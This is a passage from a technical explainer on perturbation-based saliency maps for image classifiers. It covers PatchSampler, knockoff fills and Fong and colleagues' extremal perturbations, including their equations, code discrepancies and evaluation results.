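A test on AlexNet compared the approximation with an average over 500 samples for one patch position in each of 200 images. The error was close to zero for more than half of the images. The original method needs an estimated 172 minutes of classifier time per image on VGG-16, and the modified version ran about ten times faster.

The new version also produced cleaner maps. In a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave the highest scores to a large area of wall, and the new version did not. When Zhou and Kainz replaced the exact mean with the average of ten samples, the map highlighted the wall again, which suggests that sampling noise was the cause. The change was much less obvious in their other four examples.

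However, the single fill resembles a local blur, because it is the conditional mean, and an average of many plausible textures has almost no texture. Using the mean removes the noise and most of the waiting time, but it doesn't make the Gaussian a better model of photographs.

### PatchSampler

Yi and colleagues replace the Gaussian with PatchSampler, a neural network trained on ImageNet to predict an 8 by 8 pixel patch from the 24 by 24 pixel square surrounding it. This gives the network much more context than a ring two pixels wide. For each pixel and colour channel, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible brightness levels. The distribution can have any shape, such as two separate peaks for a pixel that is either black or white, or a single narrow peak for a pixel in a clear sky.

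The method draws eight samples per patch and averages the classifier's probabilities as before. It then uses a different score, the pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [p(c | x) / p(c | x₋ᵢ)]

A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 is 0.58 bits on this scale and 2.58 on the earlier one, so the two kinds of map differ in their formula as well as their replacement pixels. Yi and colleagues also compute an information gain map, which averages this score over all classes, weighted by the classifier's original probabilities. This map is useful when no class is clearly ahead. For one photograph, the top three labels were "zucchini", "slug" and "acorn", each with a probability of 0.20 or less, and the information gain map highlighted a herb at the bottom of the picture.

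In the ptarmigan photograph, replacing background pixels with PatchSampler's output hardly affected the classification, and the map focused on the bird. The deletion metric for this image was 0.002, compared with 0.007 for the Gaussian.

In a larger test on 5,000 random ImageNet test images, Yi and colleagues kept the PMI score fixed and varied only the fill. PatchSampler gave a lower average deletion metric than the conditional Gaussian, the patch's mean colour, noise or black, whether they replaced the deleted pixels with grey or inpainted them. When they used the inpainter to supply the fills for the maps themselves, the metric was slightly worse than with PatchSampler. They attribute this to the inpainter producing only one fill for each hole, which leaves nothing to average over.

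The Fréchet inception distance measures how realistic the fills are more directly than the deletion metric does. It compares two sets of images by the statistics of their features inside a neural network. By this measure, images with PatchSampler's patches were much closer to real photographs than images with Gaussian patches.

Yi and colleagues' maps suggested that VGG19 recognised the class "Band Aid" by the printed word "BAND-AID". They checked this finding by erasing a couple of the letters from the photograph, and the probability of the class dropped significantly.

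PatchSampler gives a separate distribution for each pixel, so if the method draws the pixels independently, neighbouring pixels inside the patch may not match. Its context is still local, and a square of 24 pixels may lie entirely inside a tyre. The running time is just under 30 minutes per image on one graphics processor, but using two samples instead of eight gives almost the same maps in a quarter of the time.

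Another objection is that PatchSampler is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands. Yi and colleagues reply that anyone can look at the patches it generates and judge whether they are reasonable.

### Knockoffs

Zintgraf and colleagues predicted that better generative models would further lower the scores of predictable pixels. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, see this as a fault, because the map can then leave out pixels that the classifier relies on. They look for replacements that differ as much as possible from the original but are still in-distribution.

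They do this with knockoffs, which Barber and Candès introduced in 2015 to test which variables in a dataset help predict an outcome. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the variables with two properties. The first, exchangeability, means that swapping any set of originals with their knockoffs leaves the joint probability distribution of all the originals and knockoffs unchanged. The second is that once the originals are known, the knockoffs provide no further information about the outcome. Each knockoff should also be as weakly correlated with its original as these properties allow.

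Under exchangeability, an image with some pixels swapped would be as plausible as an unaltered one, at least when the choice of pixels doesn't depend on the image. This is no longer guaranteed when a search uses the classifier's score to choose the pixels, because it can select unusual combinations.

Strong dependence also limits how different a knockoff can be from its original. In the two-pixel Gaussian example, knockoffs must have an average correlation of at least 0.90 with their originals. A conditional draw based on the neighbour has a correlation of 0.95², or about 0.90, with the original, so knockoffs would offer almost no advantage over conditional draws in this example.

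Popescu and colleagues generate knockoffs with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They set one pixel to zero, pass the image through the network and keep the reconstructed value for that pixel. They repeat this on the updated image for each remaining pixel. To save time, they make one knockoff per image and reuse it throughout the search for a mask.

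They tested the fills on 2,966 small images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, all of which their classifier had labelled correctly. For each fill, they searched for masks under the preservation and deletion objectives. To compute their main measure, the saliency metric, they cropped the image to a box around the highlighted region, enlarged the crop and ran the classifier on it. The metric is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (counted as at least 5%) minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. A low value means a small box contains enough to identify the digit. The table gives results for the middle of three thresholds for drawing the box. Its last column is the share of preservation boxes that overlap the digit's own box by more than half.

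| Fill | Saliency metric, preservation | Saliency metric, deletion | Boxes matching the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | −0.228 | −0.349 | 99.9% |
| Conditional | −0.334 | −0.374 | 99.3% |
| Knockoff | −0.391 | −0.398 | 98.5% |

Knockoffs have the best saliency metric in both columns, but at the lowest threshold the conditional fill was slightly better for preservation (−0.440 against −0.418). In that setting, knockoffs were best only for the digits 0, 3 and 8, and the conditional fill was best for six of the other seven. Popescu and colleagues suggest that the knockoff of a 0, 3 or 8 is usually another of these three digits, so the changed strokes stay within the original shape and the box stays small.

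This also affects what the map means. When the knockoff of a 3 is an 8, swapping pixels adds the strokes that would close the 3's loops. These strokes can lower the score for "3", and the map then marks areas that were blank in the original. Popescu and colleagues want this result because they are looking for the changes that would turn one digit into another. But the map then compares a 3 with an 8 rather than measuring how the classifier is affected when part of the 3 is missing.

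The method works less well when the knockoff is a typical example of the same digit. This happened more often with a classifier trained only on 5s and 6s, and some of its maps were noisier than those from the conditional fill. Popescu and colleagues used the classifier's probability for the original class to check that knockoffs were in-distribution, but this probability can remain high for an unrealistic image. They describe the study as a proof of concept and say that methods for generating image knockoffs need extensive evaluation before the approach can be tested on natural photographs.

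## How extremal perturbations are defined and computed

Extremal perturbations use plain blur as the fill and restrict the mask instead. A mask for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 50,176 values, and setting each one freely can change the classifier's output in many ways that have nothing to do with hiding an object. In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such masks by adding penalties to their search. In 2019, they and Mandela Patrick replaced those penalties with fixed limits on the mask's size and smoothness.

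### The 2017 objective

In the basic deletion search, the computer minimises the class probability plus a penalty for each removed pixel. It does so by gradient descent, which means that it calculates how the total would respond to a small change in each mask value, shifts all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. Fong and Vedaldi's full version minimises

λ₁‖1 − m‖₁ + λ₂ Σᵤ ‖∇m(u)‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(x′_τ)]

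The λ₁ term is the size penalty. The λ₂ term, a form of total variation, penalises roughness. The gradient ∇m(u) contains the differences between the mask value at position u and its neighbours, and the λ₂ term sums the absolute values of these differences, each raised to the power β. The last term is the class probability, averaged over small random shifts τ between the photograph and the mask.

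Fong and Vedaldi normally set the exponent β to 3, which penalises gradual borders much less than sharp ones. A mask that drops from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring pixels incurs a penalty of 1, while a mask that drops in ten steps of 0.1 incurs 10 × 0.1³, or 0.01. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) squares the differences instead, so the penalty for the ten-step drop is 0.1.

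The mask has only 28 by 28 values. The method enlarges it eightfold, blurs it slightly and uses the result to blur the photograph. The method starts with a disc in the centre of the image, the smallest one that achieves 99% of the drop in score produced by blurring the whole image, and then makes 300 adjustments. In a photograph of a flute, the finished mask reduced the probability of "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007.

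### Why an unrestricted search finds adversarial patterns

An adversarial example is a photograph that a classifier mislabels because someone has added a pattern too faint to see. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) points out that searching for a mask is very similar to searching for an adversarial example, because both look for a small change that lowers a class's score. A mask found this way may have a large effect on the score without explaining how the network treats natural images.

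A hypothetical example shows why the search tends to find such masks. Suppose that replacing any single pixel with the fill changes the raw class score by 0.001, that half of the pixels raise the score and the rest lower it, with no spatial pattern, and that these effects add up. A solid patch covering 5% of the photograph contains about 2,500 pixels, whose effects mostly cancel out, so the patch typically moves the score by about 0.05. A mask of 2,500 scattered pixels that all lower the score has the same size penalty but lowers the score by 2.5, which is fifty times the patch's typical effect.

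Fong and Vedaldi found patterns of this kind in real photographs. One search used the constant, noise and blur fills together on a picture of an espresso. The resulting mask had elaborate swirls along the rim of the cup, and the probability of "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to zero. The maypole search used the same λ₁, λ₂ and β as Fong and Vedaldi's ordinary blur masks, but its mask left the pole intact and put sharp marks in the sky, so the usual smoothness penalty was not enough to prevent artifacts with a constant fill.

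Three safeguards discourage finely tuned masks. The random shifts favour masks that still work when they are a few pixels out of place, which finely tuned ones generally don't. The coarse 28 by 28 grid cannot represent fine detail, and the total-variation term penalizes the remaining sharp changes. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a variant called bilateral total variation, which multiplies each difference in the mask by a factor close to 1 where the photograph is smooth and close to 0 where it has a strong edge. The mask can then change sharply at the outline of a car with little penalty, but a sharp change in the middle of a door is still penalized.

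Fong and Vedaldi checked that their masks did not depend on fine patterns by blurring each finished mask again and thresholding it to leave a simple shape. They applied these shapes to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with constant, noise and blur fills. As they raised the threshold and the shapes grew, the probability of the class fell quickly with all three fills, although the masks had been found using only blur. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from one delicate pattern, but weaker evidence that the shapes cover the right region. A large patch of grey or noise often lowers the score wherever it lies, and the test did not include patches of equal size placed elsewhere.

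### Weights without a clear meaning

The penalties also create a problem, because someone has to choose their weights. Fong and Vedaldi's default for λ₁ is 0.0001. If the penalty applies to the 28 by 28 mask, as their formula is written, then removing another 100 of its 784 values, about an eighth of the photograph, adds 0.01 to the penalty. That counts as much as a change of one percentage point in probability. Nothing about the photograph or the classifier makes this trade-off correct, and it would change if the objective used raw class scores instead of probabilities.

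The choice of settings also depends on the task. When Fong and Vedaldi tested how well their masks located objects, they raised λ₁ tenfold, reduced β to 2 and minimised the probabilities of the top five classes together. Their method failed to produce useful maps for very small objects, which they attribute to the two penalties. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) lists the need to balance these settings as a drawback of the method.

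*Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* shows the 2017 masks for the first 60 images of ImageNet's validation set. Some miss the object completely or have an unnatural speckled texture, and each covers a single connected area even when the photograph contains several objects of the same class. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi think the trade-off between the penalties is probably one cause of this instability. Their comparison with the new masks is not perfectly controlled, because the old masks explain GoogLeNet and the new ones explain VGG16. They used GoogLeNet for the old method because the method had been tuned for it.

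*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* deals with a similar trade-off in networks trained to predict masks. Without any penalty, such a network may learn to keep the whole image or remove all of it. The paper therefore applies the size penalty only when the mask already works, for example when the classifier labels the kept part correctly. This prevents the penalty from shrinking a mask that is already too small, but the penalty's weight still has to be chosen.

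### The smallest mask that reaches the target

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* removes the size of the mask from the trade-off by fixing it in advance. Let Φ(m ⊗ x) be the classifier's score for photograph x when mask m preserves some pixels and blurs the rest. The best mask of area a is

m_a = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x), over masks m in 𝓜 with ‖m‖₁ = a|Ω|

Here |Ω| is the number of pixels and 𝓜 is a fixed set of sufficiently smooth masks. For a = 0.1, the method searches for the smooth mask that keeps exactly a tenth of the photograph and gives the highest score. Size and smoothness are now constraints, so only the score is optimised.

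The extremal perturbation comes from repeating this search for different areas and taking the smallest that reaches a target score Φ₀:

a* = min{a : Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀}

The target can be any fraction of the score for the intact photograph. In their experiments, Fong and colleagues require the full score, measured before the softmax. A mask can reach the full score while hiding most of the image because blurring the surroundings sometimes raises the score. In one photograph of a porcupine, the preserved region scored higher than the whole image once the region covered about 15% of the picture.

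By this definition, if a* is 20%, no smooth mask that keeps less than 20% of the photograph reaches the target. Fong and colleagues consider this the main reason a single extremal mask is informative. In practice the claim is weaker, because gradient descent may miss the best mask and they try only six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%). For the porcupine, testing these areas would give 20%, although the score crosses the target at about 15%. Among the photographs in the supplement, a mousetrap needed only 5% of the image and one of the vultures needed 80%.

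### Preservation, deletion and hybrid forms

The definition above is the preservation form. The deletion form minimises Φ((1 − m) ⊗ x) to find the region of a given area that lowers the score most when blurred. Here m marks the region to blur, whereas in the 2017 deletion search a mask value of 1 meant that a pixel was kept.

The hybrid form maximises the difference between the two scores:

Φ(m ⊗ x) − Φ((1 − m) ⊗ x)

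Suppose that one region of a photograph, containing a wheel and a strip of bodywork, scores 18 for "car" on its own, and the rest of the photograph scores 15. A second region of the same area, containing parts of both wheels, the windows and the headlights, scores 16 on its own, and the rest of the photograph scores 5. Preservation selects the first region because 18 is higher than 16. The hybrid form selects the second because the difference between its two scores is 11, compared with 3 for the first.

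The idea for the hybrid objective comes from Dabkowski and Gal, who wanted one region that is both sufficient and necessary for recognition. The objective doesn't guarantee either property, because a large difference can come from an excellent result on one term and a mediocre result on the other. Fong and colleagues use preservation for most of their experiments and the hybrid objective for a test in which they randomise the network's weights.

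### Holding the area fixed

Gradient descent requires a quantity that changes gradually, so mask values can range from 0 to 1, and a penalty applies to any mask whose area is wrong. A penalty based only on the total of the values would be simple but would not produce a clear selection of pixels. In a ten-pixel image with a target area of 30%, for example, setting every mask value to 0.3 gives the correct total of 3 but does not distinguish the pixels to keep from the rest.

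Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the values that an ideal mask would have. For ten pixels and an area of 0.3, the ideal sorted list is seven zeros followed by three ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists:

R_a(m) = ‖vecsort(m) − r_a‖²

In this formula, vecsort(m) is the sorted list of mask values and r_a the ideal list. Suppose the current values, once sorted, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The first six match. The other four differ from their ideal values by 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the penalty is

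0.2² + 0.4² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.21

With a weight of 300, a penalty of 0.21 lowers the score by 63. A mask with every pixel at 0.3 has a penalty of 7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7² = 2.1, ten times as large, even though its values add up to the target total of 3.

Sorting discards the positions of the pixels, so the penalty doesn't favour any part of the image. To update the mask, Fong and colleagues record the original order and undo the sort, which returns each correction to the pixel it came from. In the example, the penalty pushes the pixel at 0.2 down to 0 and the pixels at 0.6 and 0.9 up to 1. The classifier's score can still change the ranking. If raising the pixel at 0.2 helps the score enough, its value can rise above that of the pixel at 0.6, and the penalty then pushes the first towards 1 and the second towards 0.

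This method reintroduces a weight, the λ in

m_a = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x) − λR_a(m), over masks m in 𝓜

The weight λ only enforces the mask's area and doesn't trade area off against score, so Fong and colleagues make it as large as the calculation allows. Once the area is nearly correct, raising λ further has little effect on the choice of mask.

The penalty never quite reaches zero, because a smooth mask has some intermediate values at its borders that never match the ideal list. A long, winding border contains more of these values than a short one, so the penalty also favours compact regions.

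### Making the mask smooth

An area limit alone would still allow scattered pixels, as in the earlier example. To prevent this, the method builds the final mask from a coarser grid of values m̄, using a small, bump-shaped kernel k to spread each value over the surrounding pixels.

Ordinary convolution, the usual way to smooth an image, replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. For example, a kernel of (0.5, 1, 0.5), divided by its sum so that the weights add up to 1, turns the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0). The peak drops to 0.5, so the pixel that the mask should preserve is now half blurred. Without the division, the peak stays at 1, but two neighbouring ones would each become 1.5, which is not a valid mask value.

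Max-convolution multiplies in the same way but takes the largest product instead of adding them up:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) m̄(v)

The row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0. The peak stays at 1, and the values on either side still slope down. If two neighbouring values are 1, both stay at 1.

Fong and colleagues prove two properties of this operation for a kernel whose values lie between 0 and 1 and whose centre is 1. First, the result at each position is at least as large as the original value, because one of the products is always the original value times 1, and it never exceeds 1. Second, the smoothed mask never changes faster from place to place than the kernel does, so it can't contain a single sharp dot unless the kernel is itself a sharp dot. Suppose the mask is lower at position w than at position u. The grid value m̄(v) that produces the maximum at u is also a candidate for the maximum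 at w, so the mask at w is at least k(w − v) m̄(v). The difference between the two mask values therefore can't exceed the difference between k(u − v) and k(w − v).

A strict maximum is awkward for gradient descent because only the grid value with the largest product affects the result, so the others receive no information about how to change. Fong and colleagues replace it with a smooth maximum:

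smax f = Σ f(u) exp(f(u)/T) / Σ exp(f(u)/T)

This is a weighted average in which larger values have larger weights, and lowering the temperature T increases their share of the weight. For the values 0, 1 and 0, T = 3 gives 0.41, not far from the ordinary average of 0.33. At T = 1/3 the result is 0.91, and at T = 1/20, roughly the setting in their experiments, it is 1 to several decimal places. Smaller products still have a slight influence, so the computer can adjust several grid values at once.

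### A missing minus sign

The paper describes the kernel as flat in the centre and then smoothly decaying, but the formula it prints does the opposite:

k(z) = exp(max{0, z − 1}² / 4)

Here z is the distance from the centre. The value is 1 up to a distance of 1, then grows to about 2.7 at a distance of 3. This contradicts the description and violates the proof's requirement that kernel values lie between 0 and 1. With a minus sign in front of the fraction, the value at a distance of 3 is 0.37. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* has the same misprint in its published conference version.

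The code that Fong and colleagues released in TorchRay, a software library for attribution methods, includes the minus sign. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* defines the kernel as

k(z) = exp(−2 max{0, z − 0.5}²)

In this version, z is the distance in pixels divided by 21. The kernel stays at 1 for the first 10.5 pixels and falls to 0.61 at 21 pixels. Even with the minus sign restored in the paper's formula and the two kernels rescaled to have equally wide flat centres, the code's kernel falls off faster. A reimplementation based on the paper needs the minus sign added, and it needs the code's constants to produce the same masks as TorchRay.

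### The blur pyramid

The mask determines how strongly to blur each pixel. At position u, the width of the Gaussian blur is

σ(u) = σ_max × (1 − m(u))

A mask value of 1 leaves the pixel sharp, 0 blurs it with the maximum width, and 0.5 blurs it with half that width. In the removal formula introduced at the start, 0.5 would instead mix the sharp pixel with its fully blurred version, leaving a faint copy of the fine detail. Fong and Vedaldi also varied the blur width in 2017, but their printed formula multiplies the maximum width by m(u), which would blur the pixels that the mask is supposed to keep.

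Calculating a separate blur for every pixel at every step would be slow, so the computer prepares a set of progressively blurrier copies of the photograph, called a perturbation pyramid, and interpolates between them. Facebook's code makes eight copies, with blur widths evenly spaced from 0 to 20 pixels. For a mask value of 0.5, it averages the copies with blur widths of about 8.6 and 11.4 pixels.

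The published illustrations show the hidden regions in black for clarity, but the classifier receives a blurred version. Blur generally preserves colour and a rough outline, so the classifier may still get both from the hidden part of a car. The code can also fade hidden regions to black instead of blurring them.

### The full algorithm

Fong and colleagues use the following procedure for photographs from the ImageNet validation set and the VGG16 network:

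1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record the raw score of the correct class. This is the target.
2. Prepare the blurred copies of the photograph.
3. Choose one of the six areas and set every value in the coarse grid to 1, so that the mask starts by keeping everything.
4. Expand the grid into a smooth, full-size mask with the smooth maximum, blur the photograph accordingly and run the classifier.
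5. Subtract the weighted area penalty from the class score. Calculate how the result depends on each grid value and adjust the grid to increase it.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the computer has made 1,600 adjustments. The weight λ starts at 300 and doubles after a third and again after two-thirds of the steps, ending at 1,200.
7. Repeat the search for the other five areas. Choose the smallest area whose mask reaches the target.

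The adjustments use stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, which steadies the search by carrying part of each change over to the next. Increasing the weight over time lets the mask move around early, when its area is only roughly correct, and settles its size later.

Six 1,600-step searches require 9,600 runs of the classifier, each with a gradient calculation. Prediction difference analysis with a sliding patch requires 462,250 runs for a photograph of the same size, but needs only the classifier's output. The search for an extremal perturbation also needs access to the network's gradients.

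The released code departs from the paper in several ways:

| Setting | Paper | TorchRay code |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per area | 1,600 | 800 by default |
| Areas | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 10% by default |
| Area penalty | Sum of squared differences | Mean of squared differences |
| Weight λ | 300, doubled twice | 300, multiplied by 1.0035 at each step |

The change from a sum to a mean matters most. In the ten-pixel example, it reduces the penalty to 0.021 and the weighted penalty from 63 to 6.3. The gap is far larger for a whole photograph. With the sum, a single pixel at 1 that should be at 0 adds 300 to the weighted penalty, while the raw scores in the porcupine plot all lie between 0 and 35. With the mean, having 1% of the pixels wrong adds 3 at the start and about 49 after 800 steps, when the weight has grown to around 4,900. These amounts are similar in scale to the scores, which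 suggests that the experiments also used the mean.

The code also measures the mask's area on a canvas larger than the photograph. It generates the mask with an extra margin to avoid problems at the borders and crops it before blurring the photograph, but applies the area penalty to the uncropped mask. With the default settings, the canvas for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is 260 by 260. A mask with a nominal area of 10% contains 6,760 pixels, which cover 13.5% of the photograph if they all lie inside it. At a nominal 80%, the mask can cover the entire photograph. If the experiments worked the same way, the reported percentages are only approximate.

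Two options affect how the mask should be interpreted. The code mirrors the blurred photograph from left to right at every second step, although its documentation describes the flips as random. This favours masks that work in both orientations, much as the random shifts did in 2017. Users can also choose a contrastive reward, which subtracts the highest score among the other classes from the score of the chosen class. A region that raises the scores for "car" and "tractor" by the same amount then gains nothing, whereas the ordinary reward would still count it as good evidence for "car".

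The function returns one mask for each requested area, and the user has to make the comparison with the target score. Facebook Research archived the repository in September 2021, so it is now read-only.

Fong and colleagues write that their approach removes all tunable settings from the optimisation, and *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) repeats the claim. The claim is fair for the weights that balanced score, size and smoothness, but users still have to choose the target score, the maximum blur, the temperature and the width of the kernel, all of which can change the result. For example, with the code's default kernel, the smallest region that a mask can keep completely sharp is a disc about 21 pixels wide, so the mask can't isolate a thin maypole without keeping some of the sky on either side. The 2022 paper describes the masks as extremely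 smooth and identifies direct control over their size as the main advantage.

### Masking channels inside the network

The same search can examine the layers inside the classifier. A convolutional network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a stack of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned feature, such as a texture or a shape, appears at each position. Fong and colleagues apply their method to a middle layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid.

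The mask now has one value for each channel instead of one for each pixel. The computer multiplies all 196 numbers in a channel by that channel's mask value, then runs the rest of the network. A value of 1 leaves the channel unchanged, and 0 switches it off. The area a becomes the number of channels that stay on. The search doesn't need a smoothness condition because channels, unlike pixels, have no spatial neighbours. Fong and colleagues try 21 different numbers of channels between 1 and 528, with 300 steps for each, and increase the penalty weight from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150 steps. The answer is the smallest number of channels that keeps the class score at or above its original value.

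The number of channels needed varies widely between photographs. One was enough for an Italian greyhound, while a fireboat needed 100. A list of channels means little to a person, so Fong and colleagues visualize them with feature inversion, which searches for a new image whose activity in this layer matches that of the selected channels as strongly as possible. They place this image beside one made from all the channels of the same photograph, and the differences indicate which features the selected channels represent.

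For each class, they also average the channel masks over all the validation photographs and pick the channel with the highest average. In the examples they show, the features of these channels look highly specific to the class.

Switching off a channel also fills it with a constant, zero. Zeros may be common at individual positions, but a real photograph is unlikely to produce zeros at every position in most of the 528 channels. The later layers then receive a combination of activations that probably never occurred in training, so moving the mask inside the network doesn't avoid extrapolation.

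## What extremal perturbations show, and how close they stay to real images

Fong and colleagues tested their method mainly by checking whether its maps point to the labelled object. They also concluded from the search itself that a classifier's score rises steadily as the mask reveals more of the photograph, and that no mask smaller than the extremal one would be enough.

### The pointing game

In the pointing game, a method produces one attribution map for each class of object present in a photograph. The method scores a hit if the map's highest value lies on an object of that class, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the percentage of hits. Fong and colleagues used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection labelled with 20 kinds of object, and about 50,000 from COCO, where the objects are smaller. The table gives accuracy for two classifiers on each collection.

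| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the photograph | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

RISE averages many random masks, giving more weight to those that keep the class score high. Grad-CAM adds up the channels of a late layer, weighted by how strongly each affects the class score, and excitation backpropagation traces the score back through the network. Extremal perturbations scored highest only on VOC with VGG16, where they led by 1.1 points. On the difficult VOC photographs, where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is also present, they scored 76.1% with VGG16, compared with 75.1% for RISE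 and 74.0% for Grad-CAM.

The ranking also depends on the size of the images. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, repeated the VOC test with VGG16 after enlarging every photograph by half. The score for extremal perturbations fell from 88.0% to 86.4%, while the score for Grad-CAM rose from 86.6% to 89.1%.

A mask that is almost entirely zeros and ones has no single highest point, so for this test Fong and colleagues computed masks for four fixed areas (2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% on VOC), added them together and blurred the sum. They used no target score, and the resulting maps are not strictly extremal perturbations. The results support the search for the best mask of a given area, but they don't test the choice of the smallest sufficient area.

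Finding the object is also different from finding what the classifier used. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, an accurate map highlights the snow and is scored as a miss in the pointing game. A program that copied the human annotations would get a perfect score without running the classifier. On VOC, pointing to the centre of the photograph is right more than two-thirds of the time. A high score shows that a method's maps match human annotations of where the object is, which is evidence about the classifier only if the classifier relies on the object.

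In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi had instead used a test that depends on the classifier's response. They drew a box around the region each method marked, blurred the photograph inside the box and measured how far the class probability fell. On average, the boxes that strongly suppressed the probability were smallest for their masks. This test comes closer to measuring what the classifier needs, although it favours a method that used the same blur to find its masks.

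Fong and colleagues also ran a check proposed by Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. The extremal masks for VGG16, computed with the hybrid objective, changed substantially. The evidence consists of example images, and passing the check is a minimum requirement. Passing rules out a method that only traces the edges in a photograph, but not one that relies on the classifier's response to blur, because its masks would also change with the weights.

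### Scores that rise with area

Comparing masks of different areas shows what the classifier responds to first. At 5% of the photograph, the masks kept a banjo's fretboard and an elephant's tusk, and at 20% they kept more complete objects. Fong and colleagues expected that hiding evidence could only lower the score, so the best larger mask would always score at least as high as the best smaller one. They report that this held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images and conclude that the network usually adds up evidence steadily.

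The test compares only areas below a*, the area of the extremal perturbation. On the six-area grid, an image with an a* of 5% has no smaller area to test, and one with an a* of 10% has only the 5% area, with nothing to compare it to. Both pass automatically. An a* of 20% allows one comparison, between 5% and 10%, and an a* of 80% allows ten. Fong and colleagues do not break down the images by a*, so the 98.45% figure includes an unknown number of images that could not have failed.

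The restriction also leaves out the part of the curve where the expectation fails. A mask that keeps the whole photograph gives the original score, so if a smaller mask scores higher, the score must fall again as the area grows to 100%. Since the search's target is the full original score, this happens in practically every image for which the search succeeds before 100%. In the porcupine photograph, the score passed that of the intact image at about 15% of the area, so revealing the rest lowered it.

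Below a*, the finding is more informative. The six searches are independent, so if they often got stuck on poor masks, the scores would rise and fall erratically. But a steady rise is an easy standard to meet, because a larger mask can keep everything the smaller one kept and add a few harmless pixels.

### Whether a smaller mask could suffice

The paper expresses the guarantee that no smaller mask reaches the target as a formula:

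‖m‖₁ < ‖m_a*‖₁ ⇒ Φ(m ⊗ x) < Φ₀, for every mask m

The printed formula covers all masks, but the search covers only smooth ones. Gradient descent may also miss the best mask, because it can stop at one that no small adjustment improves.

Running the classifier once on the masked photograph can confirm that a region is sufficient, but failing to find a smaller sufficient region does not prove that none exists. The area that the method reports is therefore an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area.

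A later method provides evidence that such searches can end in different places. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, replace the grid of mask values with a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired area and outputs the mask value at that pixel. They train one network per photograph, which takes about three minutes, and it supplies masks for all areas from 2.5% to 20%. These masks grow continuously with area, whereas the original method runs a separate search for each area, which may select a different part of the image.

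A photograph can have more than one good mask. When Byra and Skibbe repeated the training from different random starting weights, they got plausible masks for some photographs that did not overlap at all. For example, a wheel and a headlight could each be enough for "car", and the starting weights would determine which one the user sees. Their method differs from the original, so this result doesn't show how often Fong and colleagues' search varies.

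Byra and Skibbe then deliberately searched for alternative masks. After finding one mask, they trained a new network with a penalty for overlapping it, and repeated the process, each time penalizing overlap with all the earlier masks. For a photograph of a boat, the early masks covered parts of the boat, and the fifth covered sky and water. On 752 ImageNet photographs with detailed object outlines, the average share of the mask inside the object fell from 0.68 for the first mask to 0.42 for the second and 0.30 for the third. A user who sees only the first mask would miss how the surroundings can contribute to the prediction. However, Byra and Skibbe don't report how often the later masks keep the prediction correct, so some may be weaker explanations.

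The new masks locate objects about as well as those from extremal perturbations. On the ImageNet photographs, their share inside the object was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for extremal perturbations. On 2,230 difficult cases from VOC, it was 0.44 for the new masks and 0.46 for extremal perturbations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*Extremal Contours* (2025) restricts the mask further. It describes the kept region by a centre, an average radius and a few waves that bend the outline, and adjusts these numbers to satisfy the preservation and deletion objectives together. With so few numbers, the region is always compact. But the fewer masks a method allows, the less we learn from finding that no smaller allowed mask is sufficient.

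### Limits on the mask and not on the image

Fong and colleagues limit the mask's area and smoothness, but neither limit accounts for how likely the resulting image is. Two masks with the same area and smoothness can produce very different images. One may leave a sharp animal against a soft background, as in many ordinary photographs, while the other may blur a patch across the animal's face. The search compares only the images' scores, so it can't favor an image for being more natural.

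The search also tends to select masks that the classifier scores too high. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1,000 masks all preserve evidence worth a score of 20, but the classifier's unfamiliarity with blurred patches adds a random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 2. Most masks then score between 18 and 22. The search tries to find the highest-scoring mask, which will typically score about 26.5, and the 6.5 points above 20 are all error.

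Smoothness helps because it reduces the number of truly different masks. With only ten to choose from, the highest score in the example would typically be about 23. The selection effect is smaller but remains, and a reader cannot tell from the result that 20 of those points are evidence and 3 are error.

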